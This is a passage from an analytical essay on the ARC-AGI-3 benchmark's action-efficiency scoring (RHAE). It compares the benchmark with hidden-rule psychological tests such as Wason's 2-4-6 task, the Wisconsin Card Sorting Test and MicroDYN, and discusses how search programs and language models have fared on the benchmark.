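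The other recommendation was to measure exploration separately from navigation. A tester could let a robot explore a building for 500 or 1,000 metres and then measure how directly it reaches a goal. This would show how much each extra metre of exploration helps. RHAE combines the actions spent learning a game and the actions spent winning it in a single count.

### How RHAE is calculated

RHAE compares a model's action count with that of people, rather than with the shortest possible route as SPL does for robots. The human baseline for a level is the upper median of the action counts of first-time players who completed it. When the number of players is even, the upper median is the higher of the two middle counts, so with four players it is the third-lowest count.

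Restarting a level counts as an action (*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, 2026), so a player who restarts to undo a bad start adds to their action count.

For a completed level, with h as the human baseline and a as the model's number of actions:

Level score = min[ 1.15, (h / a)² ]

An unfinished level scores zero. The environment score is a weighted average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. It also cannot exceed the share of the total weight that belongs to completed levels:

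Environment score = min[ sum of weights of completed levels / sum of all weights, sum of (weight × level score) / sum of all weights ]

The total score is the plain average of the environment scores.

The foundation's paper is inconsistent about the 1.15 cap. Its printed formula caps the ratio h / a at 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow a level score of 132%, but its prose gives a maximum of 115%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* confirms the 115% maximum, since it squares the ratio first and then caps the result at 1.15. *Workspace Optimization* (2026), which describes an agent for these games, gives the same formula for the official scorer. On a level with a baseline of 100 actions, a model reaches the maximum at 93 actions under the correct rule. Under the printed formula, it would have needed 87 actions to reach the higher maximum.

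Suppose an environment has five levels with human baselines of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 actions. A model completes the first four in 10, 40, 30 and 80 actions and fails the fifth.

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 3.0 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% | 1.0 |
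| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% | 0.0 |

The weights add up to 15, so the environment score is 5.5 / 15, or 36.7%. Without squaring it would be 46.7%, and if only completion mattered it would be 66.7%. The model loses 33.3 percentage points by failing the last level and another 30 by being inefficient on two of the others.

A model that completed all five levels but took 65% more actions than the baseline on each would also score about 36.7%. Readers need the level results as well as the total to tell whether a model got stuck or finished every level but used more actions.

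### What squaring does

The foundation squares the ratio because it thinks a plain ratio gives too much credit for clearly inferior performance. With squaring, a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% instead of 50%. One that takes 1.5 times as many gets 44%, and one that takes three times as many gets 11%.

Squaring the ratio of human to model actions is a defensible way to grade inefficiency, but it doesn't follow from the definition of intelligence behind the test. Chollet's 2019 formula divides by experience without squaring it. A model that scores 25% took twice as many actions as a person, so the score doesn't mean that it learns a quarter as efficiently.

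Squaring the ratios can change the ranking of models as well as the gaps between their scores. For example, on two equally weighted levels, model A might match people on one and take four times as many actions as they do on the other, while model B takes 1.5 times as many on both. B scores higher with plain ratios (66.7% to 62.5%), but A scores higher with squared ratios (53.1% to 44.4%). Squaring therefore favours a model that is excellent on some levels and poor on others over one that is consistently a little slow. The uneven model is not obviously better at learning new tasks, and many people choosing a model for practical work would prefer the consistent one.

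Squaring also makes short levels very sensitive to small mistakes. One extra action reduces the level score to 64% if the baseline is four actions, but only to 96% if the baseline is 50. Batra and colleagues found the same problem with short routes. The foundation still has a good reason to score each level separately. In the environment vc33, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 fewer than five, so if the scorer added up the actions, a small inefficiency on level 6 would outweigh everything that happened on level 1.

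### Level weights

The weights reduce the harm from short levels, which tend to come early. The foundation says it uses them because a player may pass an early level by luck, whereas later levels require a fuller understanding of the game. In a five-level environment, the first level contributes 1/15 of the score and the last contributes 1/3.

The paper uses five levels in its formula and examples, although its design rules require at least six. The 25 public environments have 183 levels in total, according to *Schema* (2026), or about seven each. In an environment with seven levels, the first contributes 3.6% of the score and the last 25%.

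There is some precedent for discounting the first level. Coutrot and colleagues left the training level of *Sea Hero Quest* out of their distance score because the goal was visible from the start and the level only taught people to steer. But unlike that training level, the first level of an ARC-AGI-3 environment presents a completely new game, and the player may have to explore more than at any later point. If the test is meant to measure efficiency on first contact, giving this level the smallest weight is questionable.

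*Witness* (2026), a puzzle test that borrows RHAE, does nearly the opposite. Its main score covers only the first five of each environment's 20 levels, to emphasise how well a model does when a game is new. It reports the score for all 20 separately. Reporting early and late levels separately in ARC-AGI-3 would show whether a model is slow to understand a game or struggles when the levels become complex.

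### The two caps

Without a cap on level scores, a single shortcut could dominate the result. The foundation gives the example of a model that finishes a 20-action level in two actions. The ratio would be 10, and the squared score would be 10,000%. With the cap, the model gets 115%.

Because the environment score is capped, unusually efficient play on one level can compensate for inefficient play on another, as *Witness* explains, but not for an unsolved level. If the model in the five-level example completes level 2 in twice the baseline number of actions and scores the 115% maximum on the other four levels, its weighted average is 103%, which the cap reduces to 100%.

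A model can therefore get a perfect score without matching human efficiency on every level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* nevertheless states that a model with 100% has beaten every level at or above the median human efficiency. Under the published formula, the model must have beaten every level, but not necessarily at that efficiency.

The caps also hide differences among very good players. A model that matches the median person on every level and one that needs half as many actions both score 100%. This hardly mattered when the leading models scored below 1%, but it matters now that GPT-6 Astra has reached 99.9% in one test condition, so researchers have started to report additional numbers. *VISTA* (2026) gives total actions alongside RHAE so that readers can compare runs with the same score. *Witness* reports uncapped scores and efficiency relative to the best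 possible solution.

### The cut-off

To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. A model that finishes exactly at this limit gets 4%, the lowest possible score for a completed level. A low total therefore mainly reflects levels that the model did not complete. A model that scores 0.5% in total under this rule can have completed at most an eighth of the levels by weight.

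The foundation argues that the cut-off has a negligible effect, since a model that took even longer would get almost nothing for the level anyway. This is true for that level, but the cut-off also affects later ones. A player has to complete the levels in order, so a model stopped on level 2 never reaches level 3.

If the model in the worked example had needed 110 actions on level 2, where the limit is 100, and had played the other levels as before, its environment score would have been 33.8% without the cut-off. The cut-off reduces this to 6.7%, because the model keeps only its credit for level 1. The rule is therefore harsh on a model that is slow to understand a game but plays well afterwards. A version of the Tower of London in *The Importance of Socioeconomic Status as a Modulator of the Bilingual Advantage* also stops people at a move limit, but then lets them go on to the next problem.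 ARC-AGI-3 could do something similar, though starting a model on level 3 before it has learned what level 2 teaches would make its result harder to interpret.

### The luck problem and the April 2026 changes

At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-best human result, and no level score could exceed 100%. ARC Prize changed both rules on 14 April 2026, after people and developers had submitted nearly a million scorecards on the public environments.

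One reason was that luck could affect the score. In at least one level, players had to make a choice before they could know which option was better, and a wrong choice ruled out the shortest solution. Suppose one of two identical-looking doors leads to a 20-action solution and the other to a 30-action solution. Ten people play perfectly, and half choose each door. Under the old rule, the baseline would have been 20 actions, so a model that also played perfectly would have scored 100% if it chose the shorter route and 44% if it chose the longer one.

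Under the new scoring rules, the baseline is the upper median, which is 30 in this example. The unlucky model scores 100% and the lucky one 115%, so the lucky guess adds 15 points instead of 56. Some luck is probably unavoidable in any game that requires exploration, because a player who doesn't know the game's rules will sometimes try the right thing first.

The other reason was that a player could beat the baseline by a wide margin on most levels and still score below 100% because of a single weaker level. Raising the cap to 115% lets strong levels make up for the weaker one. ARC Prize estimated that the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and models.

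Results from before and after the changes are hard to compare, however, because the games changed too. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists new versions of 15 of the 25 public environments on the same day. *Workspace Optimization* calculated that the human baselines in these 15 rose from a total of 9,215 actions to 10,253, or by 11.3%. If a model takes the same number of actions as before, a baseline 11.3% higher raises its score on a level by about 24%, unless the cap applies. The move to the median may account for some of the rise, but it cannot explain all the changes in the baselines. If the results stay the same, replacing the second-best result with the median cannot lower a baseline, yet the baseline in one environment, su15, fell from 566 to 361.

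Researchers who borrow the formula for other tests face a similar difficulty. *Witness* uses the average number of actions taken by its own team members as the reference. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) applies a version of the formula to a maze test that has no suitable human data. It sets the reference at 70% of the maximum number of steps and warns that this is not a calibrated human baseline. Because the references differ, a score of 60% would mean something different on each of these tests and on ARC-AGI-3.

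### Are actions the right thing to count?

The best reason to count actions is that a score for completion alone would reward blind search. The two leading entries in the 2025 preview competition tried as many actions as they could to find a winning combination. Given enough moves, a program like that might finish many levels without understanding any of them, but counting actions lowers its score.

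Counting actions also allows a direct comparison between people and machines. A second of human thought has little in common with a second of computation on thousands of chips, but a person and a model can press the same keys in the same game. In some real settings, actions matter most. If a model is helping to run a chemical plant, each unnecessary experiment could cause an accident, whereas an extra minute of thought beforehand would be acceptable.

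The action count excludes computation, however, which weakens the argument about blind search. A model can write a program that imitates the game and try thousands of plans in it before making a real move. The agent in *Workspace Optimization* does roughly this, testing its plans in a simulation it wrote, with a budget of up to 250,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) for each step of deliberation. In one run on the public games, it took 9,789 actions and scored 38.06%, and the scoring did not count the plans it tried in simulation.

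Using a simulation is not cheating, because it helps only if the model has worked out the rules well enough to imitate them. But two models with the same action count may differ enormously in how much they computed. Tower of London researchers account for thinking time in two ways. The Freiburg version limits each problem to one minute, and the study *Cortical thickness in the right medial frontal gyrus predicts planning performance* recorded how long people thought before their first move, separately from whether they found the shortest solution. For models, the closest equivalent is to report computation alongside RHAE, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* does with token counts and the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard does with cost. Reporting the two separately seems better than combining them into one score, since people will disagree about how many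 tokens one action is worth.

A second objection is that the count mixes exploration with execution. The foundation has data that could help separate them. For each environment, it estimates the fewest actions needed by someone who already understands the game, compares this with people's best first attempts, and attributes the difference to exploration and learning. The estimate is probably too low for a typical person, because it combines the best result on each level from any player. A tester could make a similar comparison for a model by letting it replay a level it has just completed. If its count fell from 60 to 20, most of the original actions had gone into finding out how the game worked, but if it stayed near 60, the model was probably bad at carrying out a plan or had won without learning much.

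The last objection is that models given the standard ARC-AGI-3 prompt learn that their goal is to win, but not that the number of actions affects their score. A model might reasonably test every key several times to be sure of the rules, and lose most of its score as a result. In the Freiburg Tower of London, by contrast, people learn the minimum number of moves and are instructed to plan before they start.

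ARC Prize replies that people and models receive the same information, so neither has an advantage. But their incentives still differ. The human testers had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each game they solved, which gave them a reason not to linger. Most people also get bored with pressing keys that do nothing. A model has no comparable reason to save actions unless its training provided one. Some of the gap between a model and the human baseline could therefore come from a difference in goals, which is construct-irrelevant variance if the test is supposed to measure learning. To check this, one could run the same models on the same games with a sentence added to the prompt saying that fewer actions are better, and see how much the scores change.

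## Psychological tests that hide the rules

Unlike the Tower of London, some psychological tests make people work out the rules. In Wason's task, people look for a rule about numbers. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, they sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. In research on complex problem solving, they learn to run a simulated system, such as a small company. Psychologists have argued since the 1960s about what the scores on such tests mean. These tests have been studied for much longer and in much more depth than ARC-AGI-3, and researchers have already met some of the same problems.

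### Wason's 2-4-6 task

*On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) describes an experiment with 29 psychology students. Wason told each student that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fit a simple rule and asked them to find it. The students wrote down other sets of three numbers, and Wason told them whether each one fit. Once they felt highly confident, they announced a rule. If it was wrong, they carried on, for up to 45 minutes in all.

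The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". A student who suspects that the numbers must go up by two might try 8, 10, 12 and then 21, 23, 25. Wason says yes both times, and the student becomes more confident. But any three numbers that go up by two are also in increasing order, so tests like these can never expose the mistake. The student could discover it by trying a set such as 1, 2, 10, which breaks the suspected rule but still gets a yes.

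Only six of the 29 students got the rule right at their first announcement. Another 13 announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced any. The six tried an average of 8.0 sets before announcing a rule, while the students whose first rule was wrong tried 3.7. For each set that agreed with their own ideas, the six tried about 1.8 that conflicted with them, while the others tried about 0.2. After Wason rejected a rule, the student's next set still fit that rule in more than half of cases.

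Later studies found similar results. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) puts the first-attempt success rate at about 20% and attributes the failures to the "positive test strategy", the habit of testing cases that one expects to fit. This habit is often sensible. Someone who wrongly believes that any three even numbers will do may try 6, 4, 2, and the answer "no" corrects them. The habit fails when the real rule is broader than the guess, and Wason deliberately chose an example that suggests overly narrow guesses. The low success rate is therefore weaker evidence of people's general ability to discover rules than it seems.

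The success rate also depends on how the experimenter presents the problem. Branchini and colleagues nearly doubled it by prompting people to list the properties of 2, 4, 6 and then try their opposites. They also cite a version in which people look for two complementary rules, with 2, 4, 6 as an example of one and 6, 4, 2 as an example of the other. About 75% of people solved this version.

Wason asked the students to use as few sets as possible, but the students who used the fewest were usually wrong. If Wason had scored them by the number of sets they tried before announcing a rule, the hasty students would have beaten the careful ones. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this problem because a level ends only when the player wins. But a player can win an early level with a theory that is too narrow, and may discover the mistake only on a later level.

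Wason's students also kept a written record of every set and answer, because Wason considered memory an unnecessary complication in a study of reasoning. Forgetting therefore could not explain their mistakes. In ARC-AGI-3, the harness determines whether a model has a comparable record.

### The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test dates from just after the Second World War. Clinicians use it to assess executive function, the abilities people use to control and redirect their thinking. The tester lays out four cards, which show one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. The test taker matches as many as 128 more cards to these four without being told the rule. A card with two red crosses could go with the triangle (by colour), the stars (by number) or the crosses (by shape). The tester says only "right" or "wrong". After a run of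 correct matches, usually six or ten depending on the version, the rule changes.

The tester counts how many such runs the person completes and how often they make two kinds of error. A perseverative error means sticking with a rule after hearing "wrong", and a set-loss error means abandoning a rule after hearing "right". *The Reliability of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test in Clinical Practice* (Kopp, Lange and Steinke, 2019) found that the two error counts had an internal consistency of only .34, too low to justify adding them together. A single total would have hidden which kind of error a person tends to make.

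Estimates of the test's reliability vary widely. *The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test* (Steinke, Kopp and Lange, 2021) cites a review in which people's scores on two occasions correlated at an average of .56 for perseverative errors and .16 for failures to keep to a rule. Piper, Mueller and colleagues retested students after two weeks and found a correlation of .45 for perseverative errors (*Reliability and validity of neurobehavioral function on the Psychology Experimental Building Language*, 2015). But when Kopp and colleagues split a single session of a 48-card version into random halves, the main scores had reliabilities between .90 and .95.

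The difference arises partly because the 128 people in the split-half analysis were neurological patients, whose abilities varied more than those of healthy volunteers. A wider spread of ability raises reliability even if the test is no more precise. With an error variance of 10, for example, reliability is .50 if the total variance in scores is 20, but .90 if it is 100. A test could likewise look reliable when given to AI models that range from very weak to very strong, even if it could not separate the best few.

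The reliability estimate also depends on how researchers split the test. For perseverative errors, reliability was .95 when the researchers compared odd-numbered cards with even-numbered ones, but .77 when they compared the first half of the session with the second. Responses to neighbouring cards agree more closely because the person has similar beliefs and distractions during both. People also learn or tire as the session goes on. Piper and colleagues cite an earlier study in which scores on the first 64 cards correlated at only .31 with scores on the next 64.

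The biggest difficulty is that the test is new to each person only once, which is why some psychologists call it a "one shot test". Someone who has taken it knows that there are three possible rules and that the rule will change, so a second attempt mainly measures how quickly they notice a change they are expecting. The best reliability figures for healthy people come from Steinke and colleagues, who found split-half reliabilities above .90 in 375 young adults. However, their computerised version told people the three possible rules and warned them that the rule would switch, which is most of what the original test hides. It was also much longer, at about 169 cards.

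Birney and Beckmann (2022) argue in *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* that expecting stable scores makes little sense for a test of how people learn and adapt, because a person who has learned something should perform differently the next time. This is a fair objection to relying on retests, but if everyone improved by the same amount, the correlation between the two attempts would still be high. A low correlation means that people's ranking changed, either because some learned more than others or because the scores were noisy, and a retest cannot show which. A better check is to give people a second test with different hidden rules. AI researchers can also repeat the same test on a model that keeps nothing from its last run, as long as the test has not ended up in its training data.

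### The Tailorshop and MicroDYN

In the third kind of test, people explore a system and then try to control it. German psychologists developed this approach, which they call complex problem solving, using computer simulations. The best known is the Tailorshop, from the early 1980s, in which the player manages a small shirt company. According to *Fluid Ability (Gf) and Complex Problem Solving (CPS)*, the simulation has 24 variables. Each month, the player sets the shirt price, buys materials and machines, hires workers, and decides on wages and advertising. Players usually get six months to explore and then 12 months to make the company as valuable as possible.

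The Tailorshop resembles a real problem, but it produces little more than one result per person, and people who know about business may have an advantage. MicroDYN instead presents about ten small systems, each with up to three inputs and three outputs. The names of the inputs don't indicate what they do. In one task from *A longitudinal study of higher-order thinking skills* (Greiff, Wüstenberg and colleagues, 2015), pupils grow pumpkins with fertilisers called Florabor, Natromix and Solurax.

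*Analysing Complex Problem-Solving Strategies from a Cognitive Perspective* (Wu and Molnár, 2022) describes the procedure. The test taker has 180 seconds to change the inputs, watch the outputs and draw arrows showing which input affects which output. This diagram gives the score for rule knowledge. The computer then shows the correct diagram and sets target values for the outputs, which the test taker has to reach within 90 seconds and in at most four steps. This second part gives the score for control. Because everyone sees the correct diagram first, people who failed to discover the rules can still succeed in the second part.

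A simple system of this kind might have three fertilisers, A, B and C, that affect the size and taste of pumpkins:

Next size = 1.1 × current size + 2 × A + B

Next taste = current taste + 3 × B

Size starts at 20 and taste at 10. Pumpkins grow by 10% per step without any help, and C does nothing. A person who knows none of this can find it out in four trials, resetting the system after each one:

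| Trial | A | B | C | Size afterwards | Taste afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 23 | 13 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 22 | 10 |

Trial 1 shows that size increases by 2 on its own. Compared with that trial, A adds 2 to size, B adds 1 to size and 3 to taste, and C changes nothing. Psychologists call this strategy "vary one thing at a time", or VOTAT. If the person had set A and B to 1 together, size would have reached 25, and they could not have told how much each fertiliser contributed.

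VOTAT would be misleading here without trial 1, because a person who skipped that trial would compare each result with the starting size of 20 and conclude that A adds 4, B adds 3 and C adds 2. Setting all inputs to zero and watching what happens is a separate strategy. *Common Process Demands of Two Complex Dynamic Control Tasks* (Schoppek and Fischer, 2017) calls it PULSE when it follows an intervention. In that study, people practised on MicroDYN before trying Dynamis2, a harder simulation that updates every second. Practice helped, and PULSE explained the improvement better than VOTAT did. In Dynamis2, performance correlated .40 with use of PULSE and .28 with use of VOTAT.

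People can also control a system they have misunderstood. Suppose the targets are a size of 25 and a taste of 13, and the person who skipped trial 1 has not seen the correct diagram. They set B and C to 1, expecting to hit both targets. Taste reaches 13, but size reaches only 23. They still think C adds 2, so they use C alone, and size rises to 25.3. Schoppek and Fischer count a target as met if the result is within 1 of it, so this person would get full marks for control despite having a wrong theory of the system.

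This also happens in real data. One participant in their Dynamis2 experiment was more than one standard deviation below average in knowledge of the rules but 1.7 above average in control, and others showed the reverse. Greiff, Wüstenberg and colleagues tested Finnish pupils on MicroDYN and found that knowledge and control scores correlated at .56, so they shared about 31% of their variance. Both scores were highly reliable (.95 and .90, respectively), so measurement error explains little of the difference between them.

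### One large system or many small ones

In 2015, Greiff's group compared the two approaches by having German university students play the Tailorshop once and take three tests made of many small systems: MicroDYN, the similar Genetics Lab, and MicroFIN, which uses a different kind of system. As the researchers expected, the three small-system tests agreed more closely with each other than with the Tailorshop. The group concluded that small-system tests are more valid than the Tailorshop, and *Sometimes More is Too Much* (Greiff, Stadler and colleagues, 2017) defends that conclusion.

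In a later analysis, the group divided the average correlation between items from different tests by the average correlation between items from the same test. A ratio near 1 would mean two tests measure practically the same thing. The ratios were .60 to .76 among the small-system tests and .24 to .45 between those tests and the Tailorshop. Controlling for reasoning ability changed the ratios only slightly.

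Funke, Fischer and Holt (2017), in *When Less Is Less*, reject the conclusion, although they helped develop both kinds of test. They note that the study had three tests of one type and only one of the other. If three similar tests agree with each other but not with a fourth, they may measure something different from the fourth, but that doesn't show which measures complex problem solving. Greiff and colleagues reply that their prediction could have failed, since the correlations might all have been equal. That makes the finding informative, but it doesn't answer the objection. Three arithmetic tests would also agree with each other more than with an essay, but that wouldn't show that arithmetic is the better measure of general education.

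#### Steps within one simulation

The two groups also disagree about how to analyse the Tailorshop. The 2015 study treated groups of months as separate items. Funke and colleagues object that a player could set up the company perfectly in the first month, do nothing afterwards and still get excellent results every month. Those 12 results would reflect one good decision, so treating them as independent makes the test look more reliable than it is.

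Overestimating reliability can also make a test look less valid. To estimate how strongly two abilities are related, researchers correct the observed correlation for random error. If only one of the two tests contains error, they divide the correlation by the square root of that test's reliability. With an observed correlation of .40 and a reliability of .50, the corrected correlation is .57. If the researchers mistakenly take the reliability to be .90, they get only .42.

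Funke and colleagues suspect that this happened in the 2015 study, where the Tailorshop correlated .24 with reasoning. Two earlier studies had found correlations of .76 and .86. But the error is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because by the formula above, the true reliability would have to be about a tenth of the assumed one to turn .76 into .24. Differences between the samples or between versions of the Tailorshop probably contributed.

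Greiff's group replies that it analysed monthly changes in the company's value, as recommended in a 2011 paper that Funke and Holt co-wrote, and that this paper found no correlation between successive changes. However, Funke and colleagues quote the 2015 study's own statement that the changes "are hardly independent of each other". Greiff's group has a better practical argument. Several runs of the Tailorshop would take an hour or more, and people would learn from each run. Small systems solve this problem because a tester can fit many of them into one session.

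#### One strategy for nearly every item

The most serious criticism of MicroDYN is that VOTAT solves nearly all of its items. The systems contain no randomness, so anyone who varies one input at a time and watches the results carefully can work out almost any of them. Funke and colleagues cite a study in which use of VOTAT and knowledge of the rules had a latent correlation of .97 (estimated with measurement error removed), so in practice the two scores measured the same thing.

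They therefore suspect that MicroDYN measures a "bloated specific", a narrow skill that looks like a broad ability because the test contains many similar items. A general knowledge test made up of 40 questions about capital cities would have the same problem. People who knew one capital would tend to know others, so the test would be very reliable, but it would be a poor measure of their knowledge of history or biology. Adding more capitals would raise its reliability without making it broader.

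Greiff and colleagues reply that the same criticism would apply to any test with clear construction rules, including matrices, the puzzles in which people complete a pattern of shapes. Matrix puzzles also look alike, yet psychologists regard them as among the best tests of reasoning. They add that six rules fully determine how difficult a MicroDYN item is. This shows that researchers understand the items well, but not that the items cover a broad ability. Psychologists rate matrices highly largely because scores on them correlate with many other things, and MicroDYN needs the same kind of evidence.

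In Schoppek and Fischer's experiment, MicroDYN and Dynamis2 correlated at .42 after the researchers controlled for reasoning with figures, although Dynamis2 is faster and runs for 250 steps. MicroDYN therefore measures something useful in at least one harder task. Both tasks use linear equations, though, and Wason's task correlated much less with them, at .22 with MicroDYN and .17 with Dynamis2. The Wason score came from only three problems, so it was probably unreliable, but these results give little support to the idea of a single strong ability to discover hidden rules.

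Earlier, in *Complex problem solving*, Schoppek and Fischer (2015) listed five features of complex problems: many variables, connections between them, hidden workings, change over time and conflicting goals. MicroDYN has few variables, usually no effects of one output on another, and no conflicting goals. It also reveals how each system works before the control phase. It covers an important part of complex problem solving but leaves out skills such as deciding which of many facts to ignore.

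### What the scores predict

Scores on all of these tests correlate with intelligence. Wu and Molnár cite a 2015 meta-analysis by Stadler and colleagues, which combined 47 studies with a total of 13,740 people and found an average correlation of .43 between complex problem solving and intelligence. The two therefore share about 18% of their variance, which is too little to treat them as the same. Some of the remaining 82% is noise, because measurement error lowers such correlations.

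To support the claim that they measure a separate ability, the tests should predict something that intelligence tests do not. Researchers have mostly used school grades to check this. Schoppek and Fischer report that MicroDYN typically explains an extra 5% of the variance in grades after controlling for fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Their later experimental paper cites studies in which this advantage disappeared once researchers measured intelligence more broadly. Grades are also a questionable standard because they combine years of work in many subjects, and problem solving probably plays only a small part in them.

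In the 2015 comparison, neither test had a clear advantage. After controlling for reasoning, MicroDYN correlated .13 with science grades and the Tailorshop .12, and neither correlation was statistically significant. Greiff and colleagues argue that controlling for reasoning lowers the better test's correlation more, because a good measure of complex problem solving should overlap more with reasoning. Their argument is reasonable, but it leaves little evidence that the better test measures anything beyond reasoning.

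The Tailorshop seems to be more strongly related to work outcomes than MicroDYN and MicroFIN are. Funke and colleagues cite two studies in which it correlated .22 and .29 with ratings of job performance after controlling for reasoning. MicroDYN and MicroFIN had no significant relation to job complexity and only weak relations to income and days of training per year (about .14 for each). These studies used different outcomes and different people, so this is not a fair comparison. The results do fit the idea that a simulated company resembles office work more than a set of small experiments does, and that the small experiments resemble school science.

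Despite these doubts, PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds' skills, used tasks based on the MicroDYN approach in 2012. Short, reliable tasks that need no specialist knowledge suit a survey like this. But a test that one strategy can solve is easy to coach. If schools taught VOTAT for a week, scores would probably rise much more than pupils' general ability to handle complex problems. Wu and Molnár classified 84.3% of 1,343 Hungarian university students as proficient users of exploration strategies, so using the strategy no longer does much to distinguish such students from one another.

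### Conditions for a hidden-rule test

These tests suggest that any hidden-rule test, including one for AI models, should vary its rules, use independent items, be checked against outside criteria, and measure knowledge and control separately.

**Varied rules.** The problems should differ in how their rules can be discovered, as well as in their solutions. Every MicroDYN system has its own equations, but varying one thing at a time (VOTAT) reveals nearly all of them. The similarity check in ARC-AGI-3 should prevent the most obvious repetition, but games with different solutions may still be solved by exploring in the same way, as StochasticGoose's win in the 2025 preview suggests. A strategy that worked on every kind of problem would be a sign of general capability, but VOTAT misses effects that appear only when two inputs change together, and a pilot in an emergency cannot try the controls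 one by one.

Results on very different problems tend to correlate less, which makes a varied test look less reliable. How much this matters depends on what the total score represents. If one underlying ability causes all the results, they should rise and fall together. If the total combines separate skills, as a decathlon score does, the skills need not correlate, and the tester should worry more about covering the right ones. Schoppek and Fischer prefer the decathlon model for complex problem solving, and Birney and Beckmann think the concept has many features of such a composite. ARC-AGI-3, which has four components, could also be a composite.

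A tester should not count the stages of one problem as separate problems. Levels in an ARC-AGI-3 environment, like months in the Tailorshop, are not independent, because a player who understands the game on level 2 carries that understanding into level 3, and a player who gets stuck never reaches the later levels. Seven levels of one game therefore provide much less information than seven different games. Researchers should treat the environment as the unit when they calculate the uncertainty of a score.

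A new test should predict an important outcome that does not closely resemble the test. Funke and colleagues recommend studying people whose work involves complex problems, such as managers and scientists, and controlling for a broad measure of intelligence. For an AI test, agreement with other grid games would be weak evidence of validity, just as agreement among three small-system tests was. The evidence would be stronger if the test score improved predictions of how well models learn unfamiliar work, compared with predictions based on ordinary benchmarks alone.

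MicroDYN measures knowledge and control separately. People draw the rules before they use them, so a researcher can distinguish someone who never understood the system from someone who understood it but planned badly. RHAE records only the actions. A model that reaches the winning state with a wrong theory of the rules gets the same score as one that reaches it in the same number of actions with a correct theory. To tell the two apart, a tester also has to measure each model's understanding of the rules.

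## How to tell whether a model has found the rules

Psychologists use the term "evidence from response processes" for signs that a test taker succeeds in the way the designers intended. A pupil's written working in a maths exam is one example. In ARC-AGI-3, a model is meant to discover a game's rules by acting and then use them. But it could also win by trying actions until some sequence works (search), or by applying the rules of a similar game from its training (recognition).

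Suppose a door opens whenever the player stands on a red tile. A model that discovers this rule sees the door move and steps on the tile again to check. A search program crosses the tile by chance, reaches the door thousands of moves later and keeps the sequence that worked. A model that has encountered many such tiles in other games goes straight to the tile.

| Situation | Discovery | Search | Recognition |
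|---|---|---|---|
| First contact with the game | Some exploration | Very many actions | Few actions |
| Same rule, new layout | Few extra actions | Has to search again | Few extra actions |
| Red tile locks the door instead | Some exploration | Very many actions | Goes wrong at first |

Real players combine these approaches, and people also bring expectations to a new game. Search threatens the validity of the score when the model searches in the game itself, not when it plans inside a simulation it has written.

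### Screening out luck

One of the two automatic checks against lucky wins in *ARC-AGI-3* uses a program that plays at random. The program should not beat any level in a run of up to 50,000 steps, or any level after the tutorial in a run of up to a million steps.

The second check turns a level into a graph, in which each node is a state of the game and each arrow is an action leading from one state to another. The program starts at the opening state, tries the valid actions and merges paths that reach the same state. It can then calculate how often random play would win, or set bounds on that probability if the graph is too big to complete. Random play may win no more than once in 10,000 attempts, except on easy first levels such as that of ls20. If a player has four keys and only one sequence wins, random play finds a six-move solution once in 4,096 attempts, which is too often, and a seven-move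 solution once in 16,384, which is acceptable.

These checks rule out blind luck, but a program that learns even a little can search much more efficiently than a random player. Suppose a level requires three correct clicks in a row on a grid of 4,096 cells. Clicking at random succeeds about once in 69 billion attempts. If a program learns that only ten cells ever respond and clicks at random among those, its chance rises to one in 1,000, even though it hasn't learned what the clicks are for.

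### The 2025 preview competition

A guided search of this kind won the preview competition. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes 12 entries, eight of which ARC Prize tested on three hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose, looked for actions that change the screen and scored 12.58%. On the public game vc33, it made nearly 350 clicks without any result before it learned where to click. It completed 18 levels and used 255,964 actions, or about 14,000 per completed level.

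The second-placed entry, Blind Squirrel, kept a map of the states it had visited and stopped trying actions that changed nothing or led back to earlier states. It completed 13 levels and scored 6.71%. Fluxonian, which used a language model, completed only five levels but scored 8.04%, using about a tenth as many actions. Scoring by efficiency therefore penalised search, but not enough to stop a search program from winning.

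ARC Prize concluded that some of the preview games were too easy for random search and set out to make later ones harder to solve that way. It also added an undo action, made clear which actions each game accepts, and announced limits on very long runs. The official leaderboard's cut-off, at five times the human median number of actions, is an even stronger obstacle to random search. People need fewer than five actions for the first level of vc33 in the full test, so a program that needed 350 clicks to find the controls would be cut off before completing the level.

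The type of program that wins has since changed. In June 2026, Tufa Labs, the team behind StochasticGoose, won the first milestone prize of that year's competition with a small language model. According to ARC Prize, the model plays by writing and running Python code. The new games may partly explain this change, but language models also improved a great deal in the intervening year.

### Replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7

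Each ARC-AGI-3 run leaves a record of the model's actions and, in many cases, its reasoning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 of these records from the public games. The models had scored 0.43% and 0.18%, respectively, on the semi-private set. ARC Prize wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and checked the findings by hand. It found three common types of failure.

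Most often, a model noticed what an action did but never worked out the rule behind it. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target pattern. By step 6, Opus 4.7 had seen one key turn the container and another dip or pour the paint, but it never connected the two, and it scored zero.

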